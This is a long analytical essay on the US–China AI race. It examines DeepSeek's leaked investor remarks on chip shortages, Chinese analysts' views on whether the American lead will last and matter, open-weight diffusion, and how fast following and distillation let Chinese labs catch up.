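His main evidence is the size of models. He said that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, the ones used for each word, while the largest Chinese models had tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s or similar, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months.

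He told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train so large a model even if it spent all of its new money. A little later he said the company could force such a run through, but could not do enough research beforehand. He was thus mainly describing a shortage of compute for experiments. This fits the estimate that DeepSeek has enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations if it stops everything else.

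In Zhang's account, DeepSeek believes that it trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, has achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute, and wants to cut the lag to between three and six months. Comparable results are hard to reconcile with a lag of more than a year. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives a more plausible summary, in which DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind and is trying to catch up with one-twentieth of the compute. 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) gives the same target of three to six months but mentions only "a fraction" of the compute, so the one-twentieth figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

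The versions also differ on smaller points. One transcript replaces a rival company's name with asterisks where the newspaper printed Zhipu. Zhang reports that Huawei's newest system is comparable in price to Nvidia's, but in the transcript Liang expects it to cost 50% to 100% more and considers that acceptable.

If the figures are right, the lag in months doesn't simply follow from the gap in compute. At a seven-month doubling time, twenty times less compute would imply a lag of about 30 months, and Liang claimed about half that. Pilz and Khan's later figure for DeepSeek, a gap of nearly forty times, would make the difference larger. But the lag Liang claimed is much longer than the three to four months that Epoch AI measured on public models in the same period. He may have been comparing DeepSeek with unreleased American models or with the very largest ones. Moonshot reached the bottom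 of his target range in December, by Raschka's measure.

Liang's view of Chinese efficiency had also changed since 2024, when he thought that Chinese laboratories wasted three-quarters of their compute. At the 2026 meeting an investor reminded him of his remark that Chinese models were certainly more efficient than American ones. According to Momentum Works, which translated part of the discussion, Liang agreed that Chinese costs should be lower, because American companies do not have to economise and so never learn how.

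### An AGI without a finishing line

An investor asked Liang whether AGI would arrive without a critical point. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," he answered. His definition of AGI was fairly demanding. He said current AI already beats people when given complete instructions and background, but cannot replace an employee because it does not learn how the company works, as a new employee does over two months. He therefore thinks the next step is continual learning, meaning models that go on learning after their training. In his view, models that could do this could do everything people do and build their own successors, though gradually, over a long period. Bodies for working in the physical world would come last.

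On this view it matters less who arrives first. If AGI comes in stages, a company that is a year late reaches each stage a year late but is not shut out. Liang expected the leading models to end up differing little except in cost, time and user experience, in that order of importance. He thought China would probably produce the most AI and sell it most cheaply, as it does with many other goods. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, interprets him as assuming that the United States will keep its lead in capability for now while China supplies the world with cheap AI.

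The non-linearity he describes could make the final differences between laboratories large. He believes that AI can speed up AI research, and the first laboratory to use it this way might pull away from the rest. He did not explain to the investors why the differences would still be small.

He was also much less worried about reaching AGI than about matching American companies along the way. The one thing he refused to give up was a stable team. He said that if his people stayed, DeepSeek would certainly build AGI, and neither money nor resources would stop it. Any other trouble, he said, could delay the company by perhaps a year. In the same meeting, then, he described resources as the whole difference between China and the United States and as no obstacle to his goal. The two statements are compatible if a lack of chips delays DeepSeek but does not stop it.

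### Testing compute against the other shortages

A binding constraint is the shortage whose removal alone would improve results the most. Liang and the AGI-Next panelists all described compute as scarce, but between them they also named several other shortages, some of which look just as serious from the evidence they gave.

Yao suggested that the main obstacle was a reluctance to take risks. He said Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Training a large model is hard, but once another company has done it, a Chinese team can work out how within months. Few people want to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether any method will work. Liang's account supports Yao's. He told his investors that this kind of free exploration needs ideas and very few chips, and compared it to "having a lucky dip". If he is right, more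 chips alone would not produce the next paradigm.

But the evidence for a national aversion to risk is thin. Yao himself thought American laboratories might differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones. DeepSeek's new attention design began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months making it work, so at least one Chinese company does take such risks. A shortage of compute could also cause some of the caution. A laboratory with few chips loses a larger share of its compute when an experiment fails, and Lin's team had little left for experiments. Tang made a similar point about universities, which until recently had one AI chip or none. He expected new ideas from them now that many had more.

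Capital has become a larger problem than it was in 2024. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends more than that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Liang acknowledged in the minutes that Chinese companies invest much less than American ones, but his immediate problem was spending the money he had raised. He wanted to turn all of it into chips within six months and was willing to pay above the usual price, but he thought his purchasing department would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan that year. The supply of chips therefore limits DeepSeek before money does, though money would soon become the limit if the United States dropped its controls.

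A lack of paying customers keeps Chinese companies poor. Yao said many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model because a weaker one makes mistakes that take time to find. He said selling AI to businesses in China, by contrast, is very difficult. Lin had learned from American companies how much text their programming customers generate, and he saw no such demand in China. Liang thought demand would limit DeepSeek's sales to businesses more than compute would. He said DeepSeek's prices earn back the cost of the hardware in ten months, so he would buy more machines for customers if there were enough demand.

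Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to face opposite situations. At Alibaba, Lin's customers took most of his chips, while at DeepSeek, Liang had more trouble finding work for chips than serving his customers. Research still went short at both companies. Better-paying customers would help Alibaba only if it spent the extra revenue on research chips and could find someone to sell them.

The shortage that fits worst with Liang's claim that everything comes down to compute is labelled data, meaning examples that people have written or checked by hand. He told the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that it cost too much for the company to invest in it as American companies do. When another investor asked whether the new funding would help, he said instead that the bottleneck was time, not money or chips. American companies had started earlier, he said, and Chinese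 companies had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He expected them to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

Liang also complained that China has too many companies building large models, which spread their resources thinly and repeat one another's work. The United States has perhaps three, he said, and he expected three or four to survive in China. In 2024 he had predicted that two or three of DeepSeek's six main start-up rivals would last, so consolidation was slow. Mergers would help less than his complaint implies, because ByteDance has so much compute that combining the top five developers would not even double its stock, the largest in China.

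Liang expected companies to train enough skilled people in two or three years and to handle the data problem in one, but he gave no date for the end of the chip shortage. He called it basically unsolvable for now, because Chinese companies cannot buy enough American chips and Huawei cannot make enough of its own. This is a reasonable case for calling compute the binding constraint on training the largest models over several years, but a much weaker one for claiming that compute explains every difference between China and the United States.

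### What ByteDance's chips have bought

Comparing companies within China gives a better test, since they share a language, a labour market and export controls. ByteDance's research team has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, roughly the same ratio as between the average leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. If compute alone determined quality, the earlier formula would put ByteDance's best models nearly two years ahead of DeepSeek's.

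The public record shows no evidence of this, but that record is poor. The comparisons by Raschka and Epoch AI track open-weight models, so they leave out ByteDance. One reader of ChinaTalk's analysis commented that no serious researcher would rate DeepSeek above Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, but this is one person's untested opinion.

Liang estimates that 50,000 GB300 chips would be enough to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, and ByteDance now has about seven times that many chips. Yet he told his investors in May that the largest models in China had only tens of billions of active parameters. If he was right, ByteDance, the Chinese company with the most compute, had not used it to build a model as large as the American ones. But ByteDance may have had fewer chips in May, and Liang may not know what his competitors are training.

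ByteDance may have spread its chips over more projects. DeepSeek works only on what Liang calls the main line towards AGI and ignores video generation, while ByteDance sells video tools and runs a chatbot for a mass audience. ByteDance's research team may also run many more experiments without getting better results. In either case, money and chips have not given ByteDance a clear lead over small rivals in China.

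Moonshot, one of those rivals, alarmed people in Silicon Valley when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that the model had 2.8 trillion total parameters and that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". That estimate is much shorter than the 12 to 18 months in Liang's minutes, which had begun to circulate publicly the same week.

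Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported that Moonshot's K3 model approached the performance of leading American systems although the company had comparatively little compute. Critics alleged that Moonshot had improperly extracted capabilities from American models and had used Nvidia hardware that US rules keep from Chinese buyers. If the allegations are false, a small laboratory nearly caught up with few chips, and compute is less of a constraint than Liang thinks. If they are true, K3's success supports Liang's view, because Moonshot relied partly on American compute, both in chips and in the finished models it learned from.

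### Why they might say it

Liang was speaking to investors, and "We are only short of chips" is a convenient thing to tell them because it implies that the team is as good as any in the world and that funding will turn into results. But he also told them, though it could discourage investment, that DeepSeek was more than a year behind, that it could not compete with American companies at their scale, and that a full turn to commercial business was very far off. He put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, 40% of the round. He did not mean his remarks to be public, and the host asked the investors not to share sensitive figures, such as the number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly so angry after the leak that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list the company.

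State help is a less likely motive for him. He told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", which ChinaTalk interprets as a promise of financial discipline. The statement is not literally true, since the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put one billion yuan into the round, but he was not asking for more state money.

Tang had clearer reasons to stress the gap. Zhipu serves state customers and had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and during the panel he asked the government for a better business environment. A widening gap with the United States makes that request more urgent. Stressing the gap also lowers new shareholders' expectations, though a founder trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to emphasize it. Li, the moderator, ended the panel by appealing for more capital and compute for young researchers.

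Lin was under the opposite pressure. He said himself that the occasion called for optimism, yet he put the chances at 20%, so his private estimate may well have been lower. If so, the press changed his words but got his meaning roughly right. He also had a complaint within his own company, since the deliveries using up his compute were Alibaba's business. Yao was making his first public appearance for Tencent, and a new research head who wants to recruit has good reason to sound confident.

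Chinese executives who want export controls lifted also have reason not to complain about chips, because complaints give supporters in Washington evidence that the controls are working. These executives would do better to say that the controls have failed. Liang had a further reason for discretion. According to ChinaTalk, he remarked that his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That remark makes his account of scarcity more credible as a private opinion, but it also suggests that DeepSeek's shortage is a little less severe than the rest of the talk implies.

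All these forecasts predate Kimi K3 and the remote-access rule of November 2026. K3's success should have made Chinese labs more hopeful, while the rule threatens the compute they rent abroad. If Lin's description still holds, labs that lose compute will cut research first, because they will take chips from experiments to keep serving customers.

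## Chinese analysts on whether the US lead will last and matter

Scholars and think tanks in mainland China and Hong Kong also forecast the race, and their interests differ from those of lab leaders. They don't buy chips, but many advise ministries or write for state-owned newspapers. They also disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they are often discussing different claims. The three claims are that the United States leads in AI now, that it will reach AGI first, and that reaching AGI first would decide the contest between the two countries. An analyst can accept any of these and reject the others.

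### The US lead today

Almost all of these analysts accept that the United States is ahead. In Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, pointed out that Moonshot conceded in Kimi K3's technical report that the model trails the strongest closed American ones. She called advanced chips, including their manufacture, memory, packaging and software, China's most conspicuous bottleneck. She also cited Stanford University's finding that American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, but warned that this figure leaves out Chinese government funds and so overstates the gap in total investment.

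Li Cheng, founding director of the Centre on Contemporary China and the World at the University of Hong Kong, reached a similar view in a paper with two co-authors. As Chow (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post, they judged that the United States had a decisive lead in chips and infrastructure and that China had a clear lead in energy and applications. They thought the American lead in models had narrowed to "a manageable range".

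Di Dongsheng, of Renmin University in Beijing, has frequent exchanges with officials at the state planning agency and the foreign ministry. In September 2025 he judged in *China’s AI Strategy* that the balance still slightly favoured the United States. The same month, Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, called the situation a "stalemate". He wrote in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* that the United States used to be a full technological generation ahead, but that the two countries now differ in performance within the same generation.

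Yu Xiaohui, president and deputy Party secretary of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, goes further. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), published in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, he wrote that leading Chinese companies can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two model generations, and that generations of top models are weeks apart. If a generation lasts six weeks, that means about six to twelve weeks, which is close to the three months that Raschka measured in December. The evidence that Chinese companies can catch up is therefore good, but the evidence that they can overtake is weaker, at least for whole models.

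The analysts who reject the claim of an American lead rely on one figure, a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese frontier models. Shen and Dong (2026) cite it in the title of *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, which also states that the two countries are now level. Both work at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, and their article first appeared in the state-run China Daily. The figure comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), it was the margin by which Anthropic's top model led in March. Stanford's researchers wrote that the gap had "effectively closed" and that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

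A percentage gap in scores is hard to interpret because its size depends on the test's scale. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, which corresponded to a lag of about three months. A gap of 2.7% on a different test could also amount to a few months. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026), an Alibaba Cloud manager described China's position as "100 days behind", which may describe nearly the same facts as "running level".

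### Who will reach AGI first

Very few Chinese analysts publish a forecast of who will reach AGI first, partly because the government rarely uses the concept. In his newsletter High Capacity, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found no direct reference to AGI in AI Plus, China's main policy for spreading AI. Xi Jinping did not mention it at a Politburo study session on AI either. The few official texts that use the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, seem to mean general-purpose AI, a less ambitious idea. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, likewise writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. His chapter appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

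Companies discuss AGI more openly. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* criticises Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory interested in AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has described a route to AGI in which a model acts on the world, gets feedback from the results and modifies itself.

Silence in the press is also poor evidence of what Chinese experts believe in private. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* centres on a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream Chinese outlets covered the scenario but left out the race. It could not establish whether the writers, their editors or the authorities were responsible. This is a single case, but it suggests that a scholar who expected the United States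 to win such a race might have trouble saying so in a Chinese newspaper.

Existing forecasts are about the American lead in general. Li and his co-authors think China could end it within 10 to 20 years, but that in the short term it deters and delays competitors. Their forecast implies that the United States will probably stay ahead into the mid-2030s. If AGI comes before then, as many American laboratories expect, it would more likely be developed in the United States, so Li's argument is more hopeful for China if AGI is far away.

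Hou Hong, a scholar at Peking University, is more pessimistic. In *Why China Is Falling Behind in AI*, Paul Triolo, an American consultant who introduced the English translation of Hou (2026), groups him with people, some of them inside large Chinese AI companies, who think major structural problems will keep Chinese companies behind. They expect this especially as the contest shifts from having the best model to building the strongest system for using models. Most other Chinese analysts see that shift as an opportunity for China.

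How long the lead lasts depends partly on whether extra compute keeps producing better models. Zhang Yaqin, founder of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026) that scaling still works and that China still needs computing power and data as a base, although it has turned to lighter and cheaper models. Yu Xiaohui agrees that scaling works but sees diminishing returns, and so puts more weight on efficiency. Diminishing returns would help the side with fewer chips, since a tenfold advantage in compute would then produce a smaller advantage in quality. Neither gives a measurement of how fast returns fall.

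### Electricity and talent

Electricity is the most common reason for expecting the American lead to erode. Chan told a House committee in April 2026, in testimony published by Brookings, that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. In four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. American data centres may need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. Solar and wind plants, which often stand idle, made up about 80% of China's new capacity. But even at a fifth of full output, the plants added in 2025 would supply more than twice what all American data centres would need.

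China has no comparable surplus of chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of what the country adds to its grid each year. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient domestic chips, and Chan notes that Huawei's large systems use more energy than American ones for the same work. Electricity can therefore make up for worse chips but not for a shortage of them. It would matter much more if American companies ran short of power while Chinese chip production was growing, and both could happen within Li's horizon of 10 to 20 years.

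Cai also points to other American weaknesses. The United States depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and on China for rare earths and some processed minerals. American visa policy may discourage foreign researchers from staying. She expects American pressure to raise costs at first, then push China towards domestic substitutes, and make it more capable only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies respond with duplicated projects and poor substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent.

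On talent, Huang Ping argues that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" (creating something new) and strong at going "from 1 to 10" (improving it and selling it widely). He follows Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua, in attributing this to a cultural tradition that values knowledge more for its usefulness than for its own sake. This explanation is hard to test. The better evidence in Huang's essay comes from his team's two years of interviews at research institutes, leading companies and start-ups in southern and eastern China, which found that scientists and businesses rated the country's technology much lower than public opinion did.

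The cultural explanation also doesn't easily account for the number of Chinese researchers now doing original work. Chan told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Yao Shunyu's explanation, a risk aversion that money and experience could change, fits this better than a cultural explanation that goes back to antiquity.

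### Whether reaching AGI first decides the contest

Chinese analysts disagree most sharply with Washington over whether reaching AGI first would decide the contest. Di compares the American view to a Daoist search for immortality. He says Americans expect a general model to have a sudden moment of enlightenment, surpass the best experts in every field and then improve itself faster and faster, which would let its owner crush a less advanced rival. He thinks this moment "may never arrive", because progress may keep approaching the goal without reaching it. He expects the American AI boom to crash before 2030.

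Lu's objection, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, does not depend on such scepticism. He describes an American path centred on models, in which a few companies concentrate resources on AGI as the final goal, and a Chinese path that treats general AI as infrastructure to be built into factories, public services and computing networks. He considers neither path superior. In his view, the American path is better at quick breakthroughs but could lock the country into a mistaken technical approach, while the Chinese path is more stable but harder to coordinate, and the timing of its breakthroughs is hard to predict. Lu allows that the breakthrough might come first in the United States, but denies that it would end the contest.

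Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, calls "Who is winning the AI race?" an increasingly incomplete question in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She would also ask what kind of AI future each country wants to build, and counts turning technology into everyday use among China's main strengths. *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, similarly advises readers to look beyond "momentary technological leads". Cai told Guancha.cn that competition is moving from scarcity to diffusion, meaning that countries used to compete over how good the best model could be, and now also compete over how fast AI spreads and how many people use it.

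Huang comes closest to accepting the American view. He calls AI the "operating system" of future society and writes that whoever first takes the lead in compute, algorithms and data may set the rules of the digital economy. But he argues that China should aim for rough parity, keeping up in the most urgent areas without trying to crush its opponent. On this view, the size of the gap matters more than who is ahead, so China could tolerate a lag of three months but not one of a whole generation.

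These objections are all strongest if AI improves gradually. Di's fails if a sudden breakthrough happens. Lu's and Cai's could still hold if the new capability spread to other countries within months, as new capabilities have so far. They would be harder to defend if the first laboratory to automate its own research kept the result secret and pulled away from the rest, which is the case that most worries Americans who believe in a decisive lead. Neither Lu nor Cai works through that case. Lu's point that AGI's timing and effects are highly uncertain is a good reason to prepare for several outcomes, including a sudden breakthrough.

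### AI Plus and the contest to spread AI

The policy behind the Chinese view is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Huanqiu, the website of the state-owned Global Times, lists the policy's six fields as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It expects China to enter a new stage of an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

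These targets measure how many people and organisations use AI, so they could be met without raising productivity. An office that installed an agent but never used it would presumably count. The targets also set no date for matching the best American model.

According to Yu Xiaohui, wide use will help China's models too. China has every industrial category in the United Nations' classification, so its factories have an enormous range of tasks for AI. AI makes the factories more efficient, and their data improves the models, which then become more useful to the factories. Huang thinks China's strength in applications means the state should stop spending disproportionately on basic research and make its own companies and departments buy AI, so that developers have paying customers to improve their products for. That would also address the weak business demand that Lin Junyang and Yao complained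 about.

There are signs that AI use really is spreading in China. *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* reports that Tencent has deployed its own model in more than 900 internal uses. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, describes deployment in robotics, self-driving and smart factories as the strongest part of China's AI industry. CCID, the industry ministry's research arm, forecast in January 2026 that China would continue to lead the world in industrial uses of AI. The ministry is responsible for that result, so the forecast deserves some caution.

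Chan's testimony, published by Brookings, is more mixed. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robots are a priority for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. But he considers Google's Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in autonomous driving, and American companies' robotics models among the best. In robotics, China's advantage is cheap, large-scale production. Cai also warns that having many applications does not mean they are good, and that AI in Chinese industry, medicine and finance is workable but not yet reliable.

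Running AI throughout an economy also takes a lot of chips, and Parrack's arithmetic showed that the American compute advantage counts most there. If the contest is about diffusion, China's disadvantage might be even larger than in training. Chinese analysts who argue that the contest is about using AI rather than building models tend not to address this.

### Open weights and borrowed chips

Abroad, Chinese companies have partly eased the compute shortage by releasing open-weight models, because whoever runs such a model supplies the chips. Di sees this as a strategic opportunity and compares it to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. He urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary.

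Chinese open-weight models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by January 2026, according to *中国AI发展趋势前瞻*. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for more than half of all open-model downloads, according to Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations, whose Foreign Policy article Huanqiu summarised in Chinese. Ngor Luong, a policy analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That made Qwen the largest model family there. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which then attract more users.

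Demarais also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the most used model for two weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It cost about $4 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while comparable American models cost six to eight times as much. The savings are small for one person but large for a company that runs hundreds of agents. In November 2025 the Singapore government chose Qwen as the basis for its national model.

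Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a single download by a cloud company can serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices, so its rankings favour cheap models. Chinese AI firms have many users abroad who pay them little or nothing, and their revenue is still only a small fraction of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

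This success also depends on American hardware. Bresnick and colleagues (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, found that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. They write that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does little to stop an American company from running a downloaded Chinese model for its own customers, which Bresnick and colleagues consider a contradiction in American policy. Chinese developers' models can therefore reach far more people than their own chips could serve, as long as the US government does not intervene. Cai thinks it might, and expects pressure on American companies to stop hosting Chinese models even without an official ban.

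### Whether the view is older than the controls

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Chan argues that Chinese developers are making a fundamentally different bet from American ones, emphasizing efficiency and use, because of both the constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. Scarce chips and capital make it hard to compete on the size of models, so companies work on making them cheaper. The government independently wants AI in factories, hospitals and schools. Because both causes favor the same strategy, it is hard to tell whether support for it reflects a real judgement that it is better or a rationalization of scarcity.

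China's focus on applying AI predates US chip controls. The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, two years before Washington blacklisted Huawei and five years before the first broad chip controls. Chan treats the plan as an early version of the same effort to bring AI into industry and public services, and Lu writes that all later Chinese AI policy has developed around the plan's combination of technology, industry and governance. Huang gives a similar history of companies, writing that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent quickly applied American methods to lending and online shopping between 2012 and 2019, when they could buy any Nvidia chip they wanted. He wrote this in 2025 and may have picked examples that fit his argument, but the companies did do these things, and chip controls cannot explain them.

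The belief that it matters little who is first is more recent. The 2017 plan's final goal was for China to lead the world by 2030 in AI theory and technology as well as in applications. The essays that play down first place, by Di, Huang, Lu and Xiao, all date from September 2025 or later, when the controls had been in force for about three years and the American lead in compute was obvious. The emphasis on use is therefore older than the compute shortage, but the argument that use matters more than the frontier may have been strongly influenced by the shortage. Cai has not gone that far, and she insists that valuing application does not mean abandoning the frontier.

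The timing makes it hard to tell whether export controls led Chinese companies to release open-weight models. They began releasing many strong ones in 2023, after the controls, but ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, at almost the same time as the controls. Comparing Chinese companies with each other is more useful. ByteDance, which has by far the most compute, has kept its main models closed, contrary to Di's claim that Chinese companies "uniformly" choose open source. That fits the idea that companies give models away when they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. But ByteDance also has a mass audience for its own chatbot and needs outside developers less than DeepSeek or Moonshot does.

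Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of its priorities than what scholars write. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, particularly in semiconductors, so the leadership clearly considers compute important. Yet in 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20, although Washington was willing to sell it. Beijing may have feared security risks or wanted to protect Huawei's market. A government that expected the next two or three years to be decisive would more likely have bought every chip available.

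## Fast following: how it works and when it stops working

Fast following means letting others find out what works, then reproducing it quickly and cheaply. It is the main reason the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, even though Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute. It works only while followers can see what the leaders did, which American companies and officials spent much of 2026 trying to prevent.

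### What a follower pays

Suppose a leading laboratory develops a new model using 90 units of compute for experiments, most of which fail, and 10 for the final training run. A second laboratory that knows which method worked can skip the failed experiments. It needs 10 units for its own final run and a little more to get the details right.

These proportions are invented, but people do confuse the 10 with the 100. DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with American laboratories' total budgets.

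The follower needs more compute when the leader hides its results. If the follower has to repeat a share h of the leader's experiments, it needs 10 + 90h units of compute. Suppose it has 10 units today and its compute doubles every seven months, as assumed earlier for the compute gap. It will then have enough after 7 × log2((10 + 90h) / 10) months.

| Share of the experiments the follower must repeat | Its bill | Wait until it can pay |
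|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| 5% | 14.5 | 4 months |
| 10% | 19 | 6 months |
| 25% | 32.5 | 12 months |
| 50% | 55 | 17 months |
| All | 100 | 23 months |

The last row shows the full lead that a tenfold compute gap gives. The measured lags of two to nine months would correspond to the follower repeating roughly 2% to 16% of the leader's experiments. This estimate is crude, because a real follower also needs time to learn of a method and to train with it. But it shows that a leader gains most from its first few secrets. Hiding the first tenth of its experiments delays the follower by about six months, as much as hiding the second half.

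A company that sells a model cannot hide that the model works, and knowing this helps competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which solved hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI concealed the reasoning and did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its training method. Yao Shunyu described this kind of rapid reproduction at the AGI-Next summit.

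### Published methods and cheaper arithmetic

Much of what followers need is public. Every large language model relies on attention, a mechanism that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published a training method called Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for very large models, fixed the instability that appeared at that scale, and used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, Moonshot's head, Yang Zhilin, told the summit that Muon had doubled token efficiency, meaning the model needed half as much text to learn the same amount.

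If doubling token efficiency halves the compute a training run needs, and available compute doubles every seven months, a lab that does so gains seven months on competitors that don't use the same method. Muon was public, so competitors could use it too.

Chinese laboratories have also changed the design of their models. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks, and a router picks a few blocks for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion (5.5%) for any one token, so the amount of arithmetic depends mainly on those 37 billion. For the same quality of answers, the saving is less than eighteenfold, because a model that used all 671 billion every time would give better answers. All the parameters must also stay in memory, so US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory still constrain these laboratories.

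Attention is the other target. The standard version, full attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's compressed design stores a much smaller record of each earlier token. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Yang reported that it ran 6 to 10 times as fast and, for the first time, beat full attention on long tasks.

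These savings apply only to attention, which is one part of a model's computing. If attention takes up half of the total, cutting it tenfold still leaves 55% of the original computing. The savings matter most for agents that work through very long texts.

Shortages also affected how Chinese teams did research. Lin Junyang said that Alibaba could not run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so his team tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. Testing on small models uses less compute to rule out bad ideas, but some methods that work at a small scale fail at a large one, as Moonshot's trouble with Muon shows.

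*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same response across Chinese research as a whole. After the controls of October 2022, the share of Chinese papers on compute-saving subjects, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently, rose relative to other countries' papers. Chinese developers also copied more open-source code for language models around major US policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project, against 0.012 per American one. The Chinese increase is still small, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the first controls, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused the change in research.

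More efficient methods help a follower catch up only until the leader adopts them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish most of their methods, and an American laboratory that adopts them gets the same saving on ten times as many chips. Liang Wenfeng would reply that American companies are bad at economising on compute because they have never had to. That may have been true in 2024, but they can learn once their chips run short, so it is a weak basis for a long-term plan.

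### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. The developer chooses the questions, so it can target particular skills, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explained.

Distillation saves compute by avoiding failures, as fast following does in general. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and adjusts itself towards the attempts that succeed. On a hard problem almost every attempt fails, and every attempt uses compute. A worked solution from a teacher model gives the student a successful attempt straight away. The teacher's reasoning is more useful than its final answer because it contains the intermediate steps. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*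 (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found students trained on exact reasoning outperformed students trained on summaries of it in programming and defensive security.

Distillation is often legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells business customers tools to do this. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

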